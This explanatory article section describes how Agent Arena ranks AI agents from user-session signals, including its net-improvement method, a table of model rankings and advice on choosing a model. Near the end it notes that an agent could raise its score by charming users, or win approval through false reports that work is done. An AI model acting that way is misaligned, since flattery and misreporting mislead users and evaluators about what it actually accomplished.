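These tests are small because such care is expensive. Epoch's 11 tasks cover one organisation, while Arena collects thousands of votes on a new model within weeks. To assess a broad range of finished work, an evaluator needs a way to learn from people who already use the models in their jobs.

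### Ranking agents by what happens in a session

Agent Arena is Arena's attempt to do that. Users give an agent their own tasks, such as building a website or analysing a file, and usually see the work of only one main model. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work on images and video. Users downloaded files more than 50,000 times that week.

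Since nobody compares two answers, Arena has to find other evidence of success. The first version of the ranking, from June 2026, averaged five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve", not "disapprove" |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts the result |
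| Recovery from errors | After a failed command, the agent needs few further attempts |
| Tool hallucination | The agent does not call a tool that does not exist |

Arena turns the signals into a ranking with a method it calls causal tracing. It chooses the model for each session at random. If users chose, those with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest model, which would lower its success rate. Over many sessions, random assignment gives every model a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a lasting difference in results can be attributed to the model.

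Arena then calculates, for each signal,

net improvement = average result with this model − average result if all models were used equally often

Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their sessions. If each model counts equally, the average is 50%, so their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. If the first model had run half of all sessions and the others a quarter each, the average across sessions would be 52.5%, and the first model's advantage would appear to be 7.5 points. Arena weights the sessions to remove this effect, and also gives more weight to recent ones.

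The method can in principle also estimate the separate effects of other parts of an agent, such as its tools, its hidden instructions or the smaller models that help it, by choosing each part independently and at random. If the best model always came with the best tools, nobody could tell which had helped. At its launch, Agent Arena varied only the main model.

Net improvement is relative, like an Arena score. If a weak model joins the list, the average falls and every other model appears to improve. Averaging the signals is a choice that lets praise from users offset failed commands. Arena revised the signals on 18 November 2026.

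The rankings for that week show how much the kind of task matters, even on one site:

| Model | Text | Web development | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th to 9th | 1st | 1st (+27.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 2nd | 2nd (+19.1%) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 6th | 3rd (+18.3%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the first ten | 5th | 7th (+13.9%) |

Fable 5.2 had a large lead in Agent Arena, with an uncertainty of about ±3 points on its own score. This result agrees with the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's grading, but not with the text votes. Some of the difference may come from settings, because Opus 5.5 ran at lower effort in the text ranking than in the other two.

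Agent Arena still has some of the weaknesses of voting. Three of its five original signals depend on how the user reacts, so an agent could still raise its score by being charming. A user may also click "approve" after believing a false report that the work is done, and Arena checks for such reports in its separate Alignment Index. Agent Arena also measures something different from Epoch's test, in which nobody helped the models. Most Agent Arena users begin by handing over a whole job but take back some control after seeing the first result, so their guidance may contribute to a success.

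### Choosing a model with the help of the ranking

The evidence supports using a text ranking to choose an assistant for everyday conversation, because that is close to what the voters were doing. A user can reasonably choose among the leading models on price or speed, and rule out a model that trails them by hundreds of points. A developer can also use votes to find out whether people like a new version's manner, but the votes don't prove that the new version is more accurate.

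For other kinds of work, a reader should look for the ranking closest to the task. Someone building a website would learn more from the web development votes than from the text ranking, and someone choosing an AI agent would learn more from Agent Arena. For factual questions, Arena's *Product Changelog* records a July 2026 ranking that considers accuracy as well as preference. AutoEvals, which Arena introduced the same month, is less useful as a check on the voters. It ranks models using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences, so it may repeat the voters' mistakes.

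A text rank is poor evidence that a model can take over a job. It does not show whether any model is good enough, and it did not reflect a twofold difference among the leaders in completed freelance projects. A company could use the ranking to pick a few models, give them some of its own past tasks, and have the people who normally do the work grade the results against criteria they wrote beforehand. Epoch did this with a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from its test and now partly automates it.
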